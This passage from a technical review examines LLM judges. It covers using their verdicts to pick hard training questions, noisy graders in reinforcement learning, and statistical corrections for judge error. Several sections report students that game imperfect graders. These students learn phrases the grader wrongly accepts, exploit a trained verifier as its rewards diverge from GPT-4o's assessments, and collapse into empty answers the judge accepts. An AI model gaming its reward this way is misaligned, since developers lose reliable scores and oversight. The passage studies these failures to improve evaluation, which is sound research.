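The researchers also removed questions on which the judge gave different verdicts to the same answer. Many of these inconsistencies came from underspecified questions. With a reference of 3.5 m/s, the judge might accept or reject 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s, so they rewrote such questions to specify the units, the precision and the values of any constants. Repeated grading only reveals errors that vary between runs, so it would not catch a judge that always rejects 3.51 m/s.

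For questions adapted from online science forums, a model then reviewed the question, the reference and several graded attempts together to find out why attempts had failed:

| What the model looked for | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Several attempts agree with each other but not with the reference | Wrong reference |
| A rejected attempt is right under another reading of the question | Ambiguous question |
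| Equivalent answers received different verdicts | Inconsistent judge |
| None of these | The question is hard |

This sorts rejected answers by cause, which a pass rate alone can't do, but the reviewing model can also make mistakes. The Beam report does not say how many questions each check removed or how often the diagnosis was right.

False accepts are harder to filter out. The Beam researchers dropped questions with easily guessed answers, such as yes/no questions, and limited most answers to 200 characters so that a model couldn't list several possibilities. But if the models have learned the same mistake that appears in the reference answer, their attempts will match it, the judge will consistently accept them, and the strong model may well outscore the weak one. The question will then pass all of these checks even though its reference answer is wrong.

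## What happens to a student trained on the verdicts?

A developer can use a judge's verdicts to choose training questions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lion, TAPIR and s1 all used verdicts to choose questions, and all three reported better students. But none of them tested how much the judge contributed, which would require training one student on questions the judge called hard and another on the same number of random questions, with the same teacher answering both sets.

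### Lion: varying the sorting rule

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied Lion's sorting rule and retrained the 7-billion-parameter student each time. The first test had 80 open-ended questions. GPT-4 graded the answers, and each version's score was expressed as a percentage of the score GPT-4 gave ChatGPT. The other two tests, AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), were multiple choice and needed no judge. AGIEval uses exams such as the SAT and LSAT, and BBH collects tasks on which earlier models did worse than people.

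| Cutoff for "hard" | New instructions modelled on | GPT-4's scores | AGIEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half hard, half easy | 89.6 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
| 1 (Lion's rule) | Half hard, half easy | 93.8 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| 2 | Half hard, half easy | 92.2 | 24.6 | 31.3 |
| 1 | All hard | 89.6 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| 1 | All easy | 90.0 | 22.1 | 24.3 |

With a cutoff of 0, an instruction counts as hard even when the student ties with the teacher, so the label means little. Raising the cutoff to 1 added 5.5 points to the student's score on BBH. The test has 5,511 questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain that gap, although luck in training might. Training on hard instructions also gave better results than training on easy ones on both exams, but not when GPT-4 did the scoring. ChatGPT followed different directions when it wrote the two kinds of instruction, so they may differ in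 more than difficulty.

The exam scores partly measure answer format. The scoring program read only the first capital letter of each reply, so a student that began with a full sentence usually failed. On a BBH task with seven options, where guessing would score 14.3%, the rival student Vicuna-7B scored 1.2% and Lion-7B scored 14.4%. The paper reports this as a 1,100% improvement, but Lion may only have learned to answer with a letter.

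When GPT-4 graded the answers, the 13-billion-parameter version of Lion earned 98% of ChatGPT's score, but its accuracy on either exam was less than three quarters of ChatGPT's. Lion was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and a judge may reward a familiar style even when the reasoning is weaker.

### TAPIR: less data, higher scores

In 2024, Yue and colleagues tested TAPIR by adding its parts one at a time. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of comparisons a student wins against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

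| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Alpaca instructions | 52,000 | 2.28 | 5.07 |
| Only those the judge called hard | 11,000 | 4.76 | 6.23 |
| The same, with rewritten answers | 11,000 | 5.17 | 6.28 |
| Hard instructions plus new ones like them | 70,000 | 5.83 | 6.43 |
| With task quotas and rewritten answers | 70,000 | 7.05 | 6.71 |
| With training in three rounds as well | 70,000 | 7.80 | 6.74 |

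The win rate doubles from the first row to the second with four fifths less data, but better answers could explain much of the gain. The 52,000 original answers came from an older OpenAI model, while TAPIR's came from ChatGPT. The MT-Bench score in the first row is identical to the one the paper gives for the original Alpaca model, so the student in that row probably learned from the older answers. There is also no student trained on 11,000 random instructions, which might have done just as well.

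Tests without a judge showed little change. Yue and colleagues also applied the full method to four Qwen models that had already been trained to chat. The 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose from 4.48 to 12.48, but its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 54.3% to 53.6%. MMLU accuracy also fell slightly for the other three sizes. The method was meant to improve instruction-following, so flat knowledge scores don't show that it failed, but the evidence for improvement still depends on a language model's grades.

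### s1: four problems

Muennighoff and colleagues compared the thousand questions they chose for s1 with other selections from the same pool. The table gives accuracy in percent on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

| Training questions | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly across subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
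| The s1 selection | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the s1 selection's lead over the random one amounts to four problems. A model trained on the whole pool solved one more than the model trained on the s1 selection, but its training took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. The selection's clearest benefit is therefore the computing time it saved.

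The random selection uses neither the difficulty filter nor the spread across subjects, so it can't separate their effects. The selection spread across subjects is a closer comparison because it leaves out only the difficulty filter. The student trained on it solved seven fewer AIME problems than the one trained on s1's selection, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 to 40 percentage points. Even so, s1's advantage could come from Claude's verdicts, the preference for questions with long reasoning, or the 384 questions that skipped the difficulty filter.

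Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on a thousand questions chosen purely by the length of Gemini's reasoning, without Claude's verdicts. It beat s1 on GPQA, scoring 59.6%, but did worse than s1 on MATH-500, scoring 90.4%. No run removed only Claude's filter, so the filter's contribution remains unknown.

### Does training on hard questions help with easy ones?

Even with questions perfectly sorted by difficulty, a developer must still decide which ones to train on. Kordi and colleagues review five earlier studies that disagree about which to choose. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that easy data prepared models for hard questions almost as well as hard data did, and Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training only on easy tasks could beat training on all of them. Zhe Yang and colleagues (2024) favoured hard data, as did Pikus and colleagues (2025), who used GRPO. Ding and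 colleagues (2024) found that training helps most on questions of similar difficulty. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI also ran easy-to-hard experiments in 2023 while studying whether strong models can learn from weak supervision.

In an experiment published in November 2025, Kordi and colleagues used finer divisions, ranking the questions in each of six benchmarks by model-based difficulty estimates and splitting each ranking into ten equal bins. To check the estimates, they tested newer Qwen3 models that they hadn't used to produce them, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

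They then trained each of seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. The training was supervised, so each model learned to reproduce the given answers. After training a model on one bin, they tested it on the other nine and compared its accuracy with its accuracy before this training.

Gains were largest in bins close in difficulty to the training bin and shrank as the difference grew. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby bins, but its performance dropped quickly in the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest questions made it worse at easy ones than it had been before this training. On ARC, a set of school science questions, however, almost no gains carried over to other bins. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate gains across levels, while the Llama models showed none for most bins.

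The experimental setup may explain some of this. Each bin held only about 76 questions in the smallest benchmark and 1,200 in the largest, and each model made five passes through its bin. Faulty answer keys are also concentrated in the hardest bin, so training only on that bin could hurt a model because some answers are wrong as well as because the questions are hard.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. That can't be the whole explanation, since Pikus and colleagues also measured difficulty with models. Both results could still be right, because Pikus and colleagues used reinforcement learning and Kordi and colleagues tested only supervised training.

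For supervised training, the evidence favours keeping a range of difficulties. Lion's results also support this: an even mix of hard and easy examples beat either extreme on all three tests. A student trained only on hard questions may still do well on a hard test like AIME, but that is weak evidence of how it handles easier problems. Kordi and colleagues trained on single difficulty bins, so they did not test mixtures or a schedule like TAPIR's.

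### When the verdict is the reward

Reinforcement learning makes accepted answers more likely, so a grader's mistakes affect what the student writes next. The effect depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

Random errors don't depend on what an answer looks like, only on whether it is right. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so what matters is how much more often the grader accepts a right answer than a wrong one:

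J = 1 − a − r.

If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, J is 0.7. Right answers are still accepted more often than wrong ones, so the student learns, but more slowly than with a perfect grader. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 they push the student towards wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi describe code generation experiments that broadly followed this rule. But J doesn't fully predict the result, even when errors are random. At J = 0.3, students ended with a score of 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

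A grader's systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. If the grader wrongly rejects answers with that feature, the student can learn to avoid it, which does little lasting harm. But a student can also learn to produce a feature that the grader wrongly accepts, and then it can pass with wrong answers.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added both kinds of error to a grader. They trained two students, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these sums perfectly, so the researchers knew the true score. They set the difficulty so that a student would start at about 20% correct and, with a perfect grader, reach about 90%. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four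 answers per question.

| What the grader got wrong | What happened to the student |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Learned more slowly, with a similar final score |
| Rejected right answers in a common format | Dropped the format, then learned normally |
| Rejected right answers written in English | Learned after a longer delay |
| Accepted answers close to the right one | Improved, then stalled |
| Accepted any answer containing a certain word | Stalled or collapsed, depending on the word |

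Gupta and Joshi note one exception to the first row. OLMo's final score was lower when the grader randomly rejected half of its right answers.

The English case shows that an initial error rate can mislead. The grader rejected almost every right answer at first, so J was close to zero. But Qwen then switched to Chinese and began to learn, while OLMo started producing answers whose language the detection program misidentified.

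When the grader accepted near misses, its false-accept rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, although this kind of error had looked far less serious. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the student ended up worse. The one-sided errors probably taught the student to guess too high or too low.

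The results for single words varied widely. Gupta and Joshi report that the student's final accuracy was 85.6% with a clean grader, 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another. The first word tended to come with ordinary worked solutions, so a student that used it still did most of the arithmetic correctly. The second came with a style of answer that usually got the sum wrong.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a feature t,

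C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(yᵢ),

where Sₜ is the set of answers containing t, the sum runs over those answers, and A* is the advantage that a perfect grader would give each one. Suppose two of four answers are right, so that the right ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If the feature appears only in the two right answers, C is 1. If it appears only in the two wrong ones, C is −1.

They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative C led to collapse, because the false reward reinforced bad work. Phrases with a positive C tended to spread and make the student stall. Rare phrases with a negative C died out before they did much damage. To predict the outcome, a developer would need to know which features the grader wrongly accepts and what else the student does when it produces them, and an overall error rate doesn't include this information.

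Using the perfect grader for one step in ten mostly turned a stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two. The grading errors were artificial and the task was simple, and a real judge may have several weaknesses at once.

### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much grading error a student can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. Each time a question came up, the researchers made a new random draw to decide whether to reverse every test result for all its answers.

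The student's average score late in training was 0.890 with a clean reward. It stayed within one percentage point of that at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. There were only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At an error rate of 20%, the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

The way the errors occurred made them unusually easy to survive. Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage from A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

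(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With p = 0.2, one group in five pushes the student in exactly the wrong direction, but the other four outweigh it. Errors that affect individual answers can distort the comparison within a group. At a rate of 10%, these errors lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group errors and 0.900 for a clean reward.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers, which stay wrong every time the question comes up. They were responding to claims that students learn almost as well from wrong references as from right ones. One earlier team had reported a gap of less than 5% on MATH-500 with references that were supposedly all wrong, but 16% of those references were right, and Zhu and Kang began by removing them.

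They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, using its own wrong answers as the references. It ended 8.5 to 10 points below a student trained on correct references, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its average reward was much higher than with correct references, because it already tended to make the mistakes that now earned reward.

Real mistakes in answer keys did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions that ask for a database query and found errors in 372 of the reference queries. Five models trained on the uncorrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected one.

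The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. When 10% of the references were wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points, which is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. Zhu and Kang's largest losses came from data in which most or all of the references were wrong. At the same error rate, persistent errors should also do more harm than freshly drawn ones, because a wrong reference rewards the same mistake every time, while freshly drawn errors tend to cancel out. But a wrong reference affects only its own question, so the student can't use it to earn rewards everywhere, as it could with the words in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. This may be why accuracy fell gradually instead of collapsing.

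Tolerance for wrong verdicts also depends on the student. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with a clean reward, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Modest random errors can reasonably be called "good enough" for some models, but that doesn't hold for every grader with a low error rate.

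To test real judges, Plesner and colleagues replaced the Python tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the student's score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, even as the judge's rewards rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong programs for each correct one it accepted. They did only one run with each judge.

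### A more accurate grader can be a worse reward

Huang and colleagues tested whether correcting false rejects improves the student. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR maths questions, using Hugging Face's rule-based checker either alone or in a cascade with a small model. They measured average accuracy on six maths benchmarks at the best point in each run.

| Grader | Average accuracy |
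|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf reasoning model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same model trained to verify answers | 55.6 |

Adding the off-the-shelf model gained 2.3 points, and more training with rules alone didn't close the gap. The gain was 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rules reject far more right answers. Egashira and colleagues' students did recover from systematic false rejects, but those students could switch to a format that the grader accepted. A student can't easily avoid a false reject when the reference itself is in a form that the rules handle badly, so it may earn no reward on that question however well it answers.

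The last row of the table is more surprising because training the second grader improved its grading but produced a worse student. The grader's average recall on a fixed set of difficult answers rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73. During the student's training, the rewards diverged from GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers, a sign that the student was exploiting the verifier's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi place the divergence near step 450, so a shorter run could have missed it. Huang and colleagues saw no such exploitation with a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

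In other runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, students learned to give empty or formulaic answers because the judge accepted them. Half of the ten runs in one experiment collapsed this way. If a student produces such an answer by chance and is rewarded for it, training makes similar answers more likely.

### Sorting once or rewarding at every step

Sorting a dataset and rewarding a student can take similar numbers of verdicts. Claude gave about 103,000 when filtering the s1 questions, and a full run in Egashira and colleagues' experiment used 128,000. But when a judge sorts a dataset once, the student has already written its answers, and a mistake puts one question in the wrong set. In reinforcement learning, a mistake also changes the student's later answers, which can make the same mistake more common.

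A developer can therefore use an error rate measured on a sample of the student's answers as a rough estimate of how well a one-off sort will go. When the verdicts are used as a reward, that error rate applies only to the start of training.

The best grader for training a student may be a poor choice for picking out hard questions, and vice versa. Huang and colleagues' trained verifier was disappointing as a reward, but its higher recall would help keep correctly answered questions out of a hard set. A strict rule-based checker gives a student few false accepts to exploit, but it can fill a strong student's hard set with questions the student got right.

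Lion falls between the two uses, because the judge scores the student again after each round of training. The student still learns only from ChatGPT's answers, so training never directly rewards it for writing a poor answer that the judge overrates. Such an answer can, however, put an instruction in the wrong set.

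## How can a judge be tested and its errors corrected?

A developer can test a judge by having people label some of the answers it graded, then using the labels to estimate its false-accept rate a and false-reject rate r. The developer can use these rates to estimate how many answers in the whole dataset were right, but not which ones.

### A validation procedure

1. Draw a sample from the answers the judge will actually grade, taking some that it accepted and some that it rejected.
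2. Have at least two people label each answer without seeing the verdict, and have a third settle disagreements.
3. Estimate a and r, with an interval around each.
4. If the judge compares two answers, swap their order and grade them again.
5. Repeat the test when the student, the judge or the prompt changes.

Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately lets people find both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but the developer then has to weight the results. If a judge accepts 7,000 answers and rejects 3,000, and people label 300 of each, every labeled acceptance represents about 23 answers and every labeled rejection represents 10.

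| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the dataset | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Answers labeled | 300 | 300 |
| Judge's mistakes among those | 6 (2%) | 60 (20%) |
| Estimated mistakes in the dataset | 140 | 600 |

The dataset then has about 140 + 2,400 = 2,540 wrong answers, so a is 140/2,540 = 5.5%. It has about 6,860 + 600 = 7,460 right answers, so r is 600/7,460 = 8.0%. Without the weighting, the sample would give 2.4% and 16.9%, because it contains far too many rejections. For sorting alone, the third row is enough, since 2% and 20% are the shares of wrongly graded answers in the easy and hard sets.

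*Build an expert judge*, from Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, suggests that a second expert check a small share of the first expert's labels, and that both stop to fix the grading instructions if they disagree. It also suggests letting a language model draft the labels for experts to correct. This saves time, but it is risky when the labels will be used to test a judge, because seeing a model's verdict can make people willing to change their own, as in the MT-Bench study.

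For the fourth step, Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times in both orders. They turned off caching, because stored replies would make any judge look consistent, and set the temperature to 0. Earlier work they cite found that judges repeat over 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0 but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1, so a test should use the same settings as the real grading.

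### How many labels?

If a judge's true error rate is e, an estimate from n labeled answers has a 95% margin of about

m = 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n), so n = 1.96² × e(1 − e)/m².

To measure a 5% rate to within two percentage points, n must be 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0004, or about 456. This requires 456 wrong answers to measure a and 456 right ones to measure r. If the student is right 90% of the time, a random sample would need about 4,560 answers to include enough wrong ones. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many labels.

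Sampling by verdict finds wrong answers faster, because most of them are among the rejections. But false accepts are rare among the accepted answers, so a sample contains few of them. In the example above, six mistakes in 300 are compatible with a true share between 0.9% and 4.3%. Even if the rejected answers had been measured perfectly, *a* could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 labeled examples. That is enough to notice that the judge applies the instructions differently from people, but not enough to show that its error rate is low. If 20 of the examples are wrong answers, a judge that accepts 14% of wrong answers has a 5% chance of rejecting all 20.

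### Correcting a measured accuracy

If the student answers a share p of the questions correctly, the share that the judge accepts follows the same formula as an observed pass rate:

q = a + (1 − a − r)p.

Subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a − r gives the true accuracy:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − r).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to correct estimates of prevalence from imperfect tests. They point out that an uncorrected score can be wrong in either direction. With a = 30% and r = 10%, it is too high for students whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above. The judge's errors also shrink the differences between students, so two with true accuracies of 60% and 80% would score 66% and 78%.

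In a hypothetical example, a judge accepts 1,460 of 2,000 answers, or 73%. Among a set of answers labeled by people, it accepts 10 of the 200 wrong ones, so a is 5%, and rejects 20 of the 200 right ones, so r is 10%. The corrected accuracy is (0.73 − 0.05)/0.85 = 80%.

The estimates of a and r are uncertain too, and that makes the corrected accuracy less certain. Its variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − a − r)²,

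where n is the number of graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labeled wrong and right answers. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that matter little here.)

| What the interval includes | 95% margin around 80% |
|---|---|
| Only the luck of which 2,000 answers the judge graded | ±2.3 points |
| Also a and r, from 200 wrong and 200 right answers | ±4.6 points |
| Also a and r, from 100 wrong and 300 right answers | ±4.1 points |

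The third row uses the same number of labels as the second but gives a narrower interval. This student is right four times as often as it is wrong, so a mistake in r affects the estimate more than an equal mistake in a. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

Grading more answers would help much less. Even with unlimited verdicts, the margin in the second row would only fall to ±4.0 points. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) make the related point that, on leaderboards, more comparisons by a biased judge narrow the interval around the wrong number.

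Their remedy is a statistical model of which answer wins each comparison, with separate terms for the two models' abilities, the order of the answers, their length and the judge's favouritism. On MT-Bench data, they estimate that GPT-4's preference for models from its own company would raise such a model's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 60%, but they give no interval for that estimate. Their interval for position bias, −0.253 to +0.076, isn't centred on the estimate of −0.165, which suggests that the upper limit is missing a minus sign.

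### When the correction fails

The correction divides by 1 − a − r, which magnifies any error in q. An error of one point in q moves the corrected accuracy by 1.2 points when 1 − a − r is 0.85, by 5 points when it is 0.2, and by 20 points when it is 0.05. When a + r = 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so q equals a however good the student is, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

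Some real judges are close to that. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, tested how well 14 models could tell whether feedback was valid. The models recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so 1 − a − r was below 0.25. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would accept 85.5% of the answers from a student that is right half the time, and 93.9% from one that is right nine times in ten.

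A judge's errors can be corrected if its error rates are measured well enough. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that modelling each judge's error rates from five human-labeled datasets cut the largest error in the estimates to 1.2 percentage points. The best way of combining the 14 models' verdicts had about twice that error.

Error rates measured on one student can also be wrong for another. In Zhou and colleagues' maths test, a judge accepted 32% of a weak student's wrong answers and 83% of a strong student's. If the strong student's true accuracy is 80% and the judge rejects 5% of its correct answers, the judge accepts 92.6% of its answers overall. A developer who corrects this score using the weak student's 32% rate gets 96%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

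*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who uses one set of labels for several models justify doing so and report a, r and 1 − a − r with intervals. It also warns that a small leftover bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models. Error rates can also differ between types of question. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that builds the error rates into the estimate, and one version lets them vary between groups of answers.

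The correction fixes only the total, not the individual grades. In the worked example, the judge rejected 540 answers, although the student got only about 400 wrong. The error rates imply that about 160 of the rejected answers are right and about 20 of the 1,460 accepted answers are wrong. The formula doesn't identify which ones, so the easy and hard sets don't change.

Sorting answers into easy and hard sets can show where rechecking would be most useful. A person who regrades the hard set would find a mistake in about three of every ten answers, compared with one in 73 in the easy set.

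### Adding a few labels to many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to correct an average. The developer has people label a random sample, measures how far the judge is off on that sample, and adds the difference to the judge's score on the remaining answers. Counting an accept as 1 and a reject as 0, the estimate is

average verdict on the unlabeled answers + average of (human label − verdict) on the labeled ones.

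Suppose the judge accepts 73% of 10,000 unlabeled answers. In a labeled sample of 400, it accepts 296 (74%) and people accept 324 (81%). The judge's acceptance rate is 7 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 73 + 7 = 80%. The human labels alone would give 81%, but the judge's higher acceptance rate on the sample suggests that the student did slightly better there than on the rest.

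If the judge has a = 5% and r = 10%, the PPI estimate has a margin of ±3.0 points, compared with ±3.9 for the human labels alone. A weighted average of the two estimates, with the best weight of about two thirds on PPI, reduces the margin to ±2.6 points, which would take about 900 human labels to match instead of 400. If the judge's verdicts are useless, the best weight on PPI is zero, and the weighted estimate is the same as the one from the human labels alone. It therefore remains usable as a + r approaches 1.

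PPI does need the labeled answers to have the same mix as the rest. If the developer had labeled the student's answers back when it was right half the time, the judge's estimate would have been only 2.5 points too low, and PPI's estimate for the improved student would be 75.5% instead of 80%. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of mismatch biases methods like PPI but not the Rogan–Gladen formula. The formula has this advantage only if a and r stay the same as the student improves, and Zhou and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that they do.

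### Why a weak judge can only halve the labels

PPI with the best weights is also the best possible method under fairly broad conditions, according to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt assume that verdicts and labels are both binary, that the labeled answers are a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and doesn't model how the judge's mistakes depend on the question. The verdicts can then multiply the value of the labels by at most

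1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels. The second part of the proof shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the student's accuracy. The verdicts can then at most double the value of the labels.

Suppose the student gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge then makes ten mistakes, as many as the student. A judge that accepted every answer would also make ten mistakes, and its verdicts would be worthless. The most informative judge with ten mistakes would reject all ten wrong answers, but also ten right ones.

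Every accepted answer is then right, but each of the 20 rejected ones has only a 50% chance of being right. The variance of a label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 before the verdicts are known and averages 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 afterwards. With unlimited verdicts, each human label is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels used without verdicts. This number approaches 2 as the student's accuracy approaches 100%.

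In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below the limit of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It did so even when GPT-4 graded the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain a little, and took it slightly above two when a larger Llama model graded Llama 3 70B.

The theorem covers cases where judging is about as hard as solving. A judge with a good reference answer has an easier task. If it rejects only 1% of right answers and accepts only 1% of wrong ones, and the student model is right 80% of the time, 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 16, so 100 labels combined with the judge's grades could give an estimate as precise as 1,600 labels alone. For judges without references, the limit applies most often at the frontier, where people also find answers hardest to label.

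High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of students either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one student's accuracy by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Unless we know more about the judge's errors, we can trust its ranking of two students only if they are more than 20 points apart.

### When people disagree

These corrections all assume that each answer has one true label. Lee and colleagues say so, and suppose that people either agree on the label or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. This assumption is reasonable for most maths answers but not for the open-ended instructions in Lion and TAPIR.

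The alternative annotator test, from Calderon and colleagues (2025), instead measures whether a judge could replace one of the human labelers. At least three people label the same sample. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. The judge passes if it does at least as well as half or more of the people, with some allowance for being cheaper. This makes sense for preferences, but careless labelers make the test easier to pass, and a pass gives no estimate of a or r.

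Guerdan and colleagues (2025) study rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating of the same answer is reasonable. If a student writes 3.51 m/s and the reference is 3.5 m/s, two people may both consider either verdict defensible, but one ticks "accept" and the other "reject" because the form allows only one choice. A judge can then get a lower score for deciding such cases differently from people, even if all its verdicts are reasonable.

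One way to test a judge is to let people tick every rating they consider reasonable, which separates the judge's clear mistakes from its debatable verdicts. When questions are being sorted by difficulty, this also identifies the ones that need rewriting, because the label "easy" or "hard" means little if both verdicts on the same answer are acceptable.

### Rare failures at MagicSchool

A judge with even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use, had this problem with the judges that check its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and that a second judge did not confirm 94% of them. After a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although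 the product had not got worse.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes to 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure:

- **Panels.** One model grades a response up to five times, and the panel flags it only if every run says "fail". The first "pass" ends the process, which keeps costs low.
- **Models.** They chose a model for each task, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and teaching quality and GPT-5.4 for structure and mathematics.
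- **Instructions.** They reserved "fail" for clear and serious problems. The old instructions for detecting flattery could fail a response for three phrases of praise close together, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections.

The judges were tested on 2,482 artificial cases. Before the changes, 24 of 4,002 flags were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. After the changes, 43 of 88 flags were real failures, a precision of 49%.

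The test involved 2,482 × 21 = 52,122 verdicts, and the 43 confirmed failures were less than 0.1% of them. If a judge caught all 43 but wrongly flagged just 1% of the other verdicts, it would produce about 520 false alarms, and only 8% of its flags would be real. Similarly, a strong student's hard set contains a few real failures among many false rejects.

A unanimous panel removes false alarms that vary between runs. If each run has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a good response, all five runs will fail it only once in 100,000 cases. But if the model misreads the response in the same way every time, the panel will still flag it. Requiring unanimity also loses real failures. If each run has an independent 90% chance of catching a failure, all five will catch it only 59% of the time. With the same model and instructions, a unanimous panel can only remove flags, so the rise from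 24 real failures to 43 must have come from the other two changes.

Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 extreme cases to check that the new judges still caught serious failures, and the judges caught all of them. However, some judges were tested on as few as 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Extreme cases also don't show how many borderline failures the panels now miss.

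Accuracy also varied widely among the judges behind the 49% figure. The two that look for malformed and cut-off responses made 30 flags, all real. Of the other judges' 58 flags, 13 (22%) were real. (An appendix describes the 20 flags for incomplete responses as real, but the main text calls them false, and only the main text's version fits the total of 43 real flags.) The researchers tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases and used different methods to check the flags before and after the changes, so the improvement on new cases may be smaller. They did not test the three changes separately.

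A developer could apply the panel rule to sorting by putting a question in the hard set only if every run of the judge rejects the student's answer. The hard set would then contain fewer questions the student got right, but more of the questions it got wrong would end up in the easy set.

### Google's guidance

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends grading the same output several times and measuring how much the scores vary, comparing the verdicts with experts' using a measure that corrects for chance, and using more than one judge.

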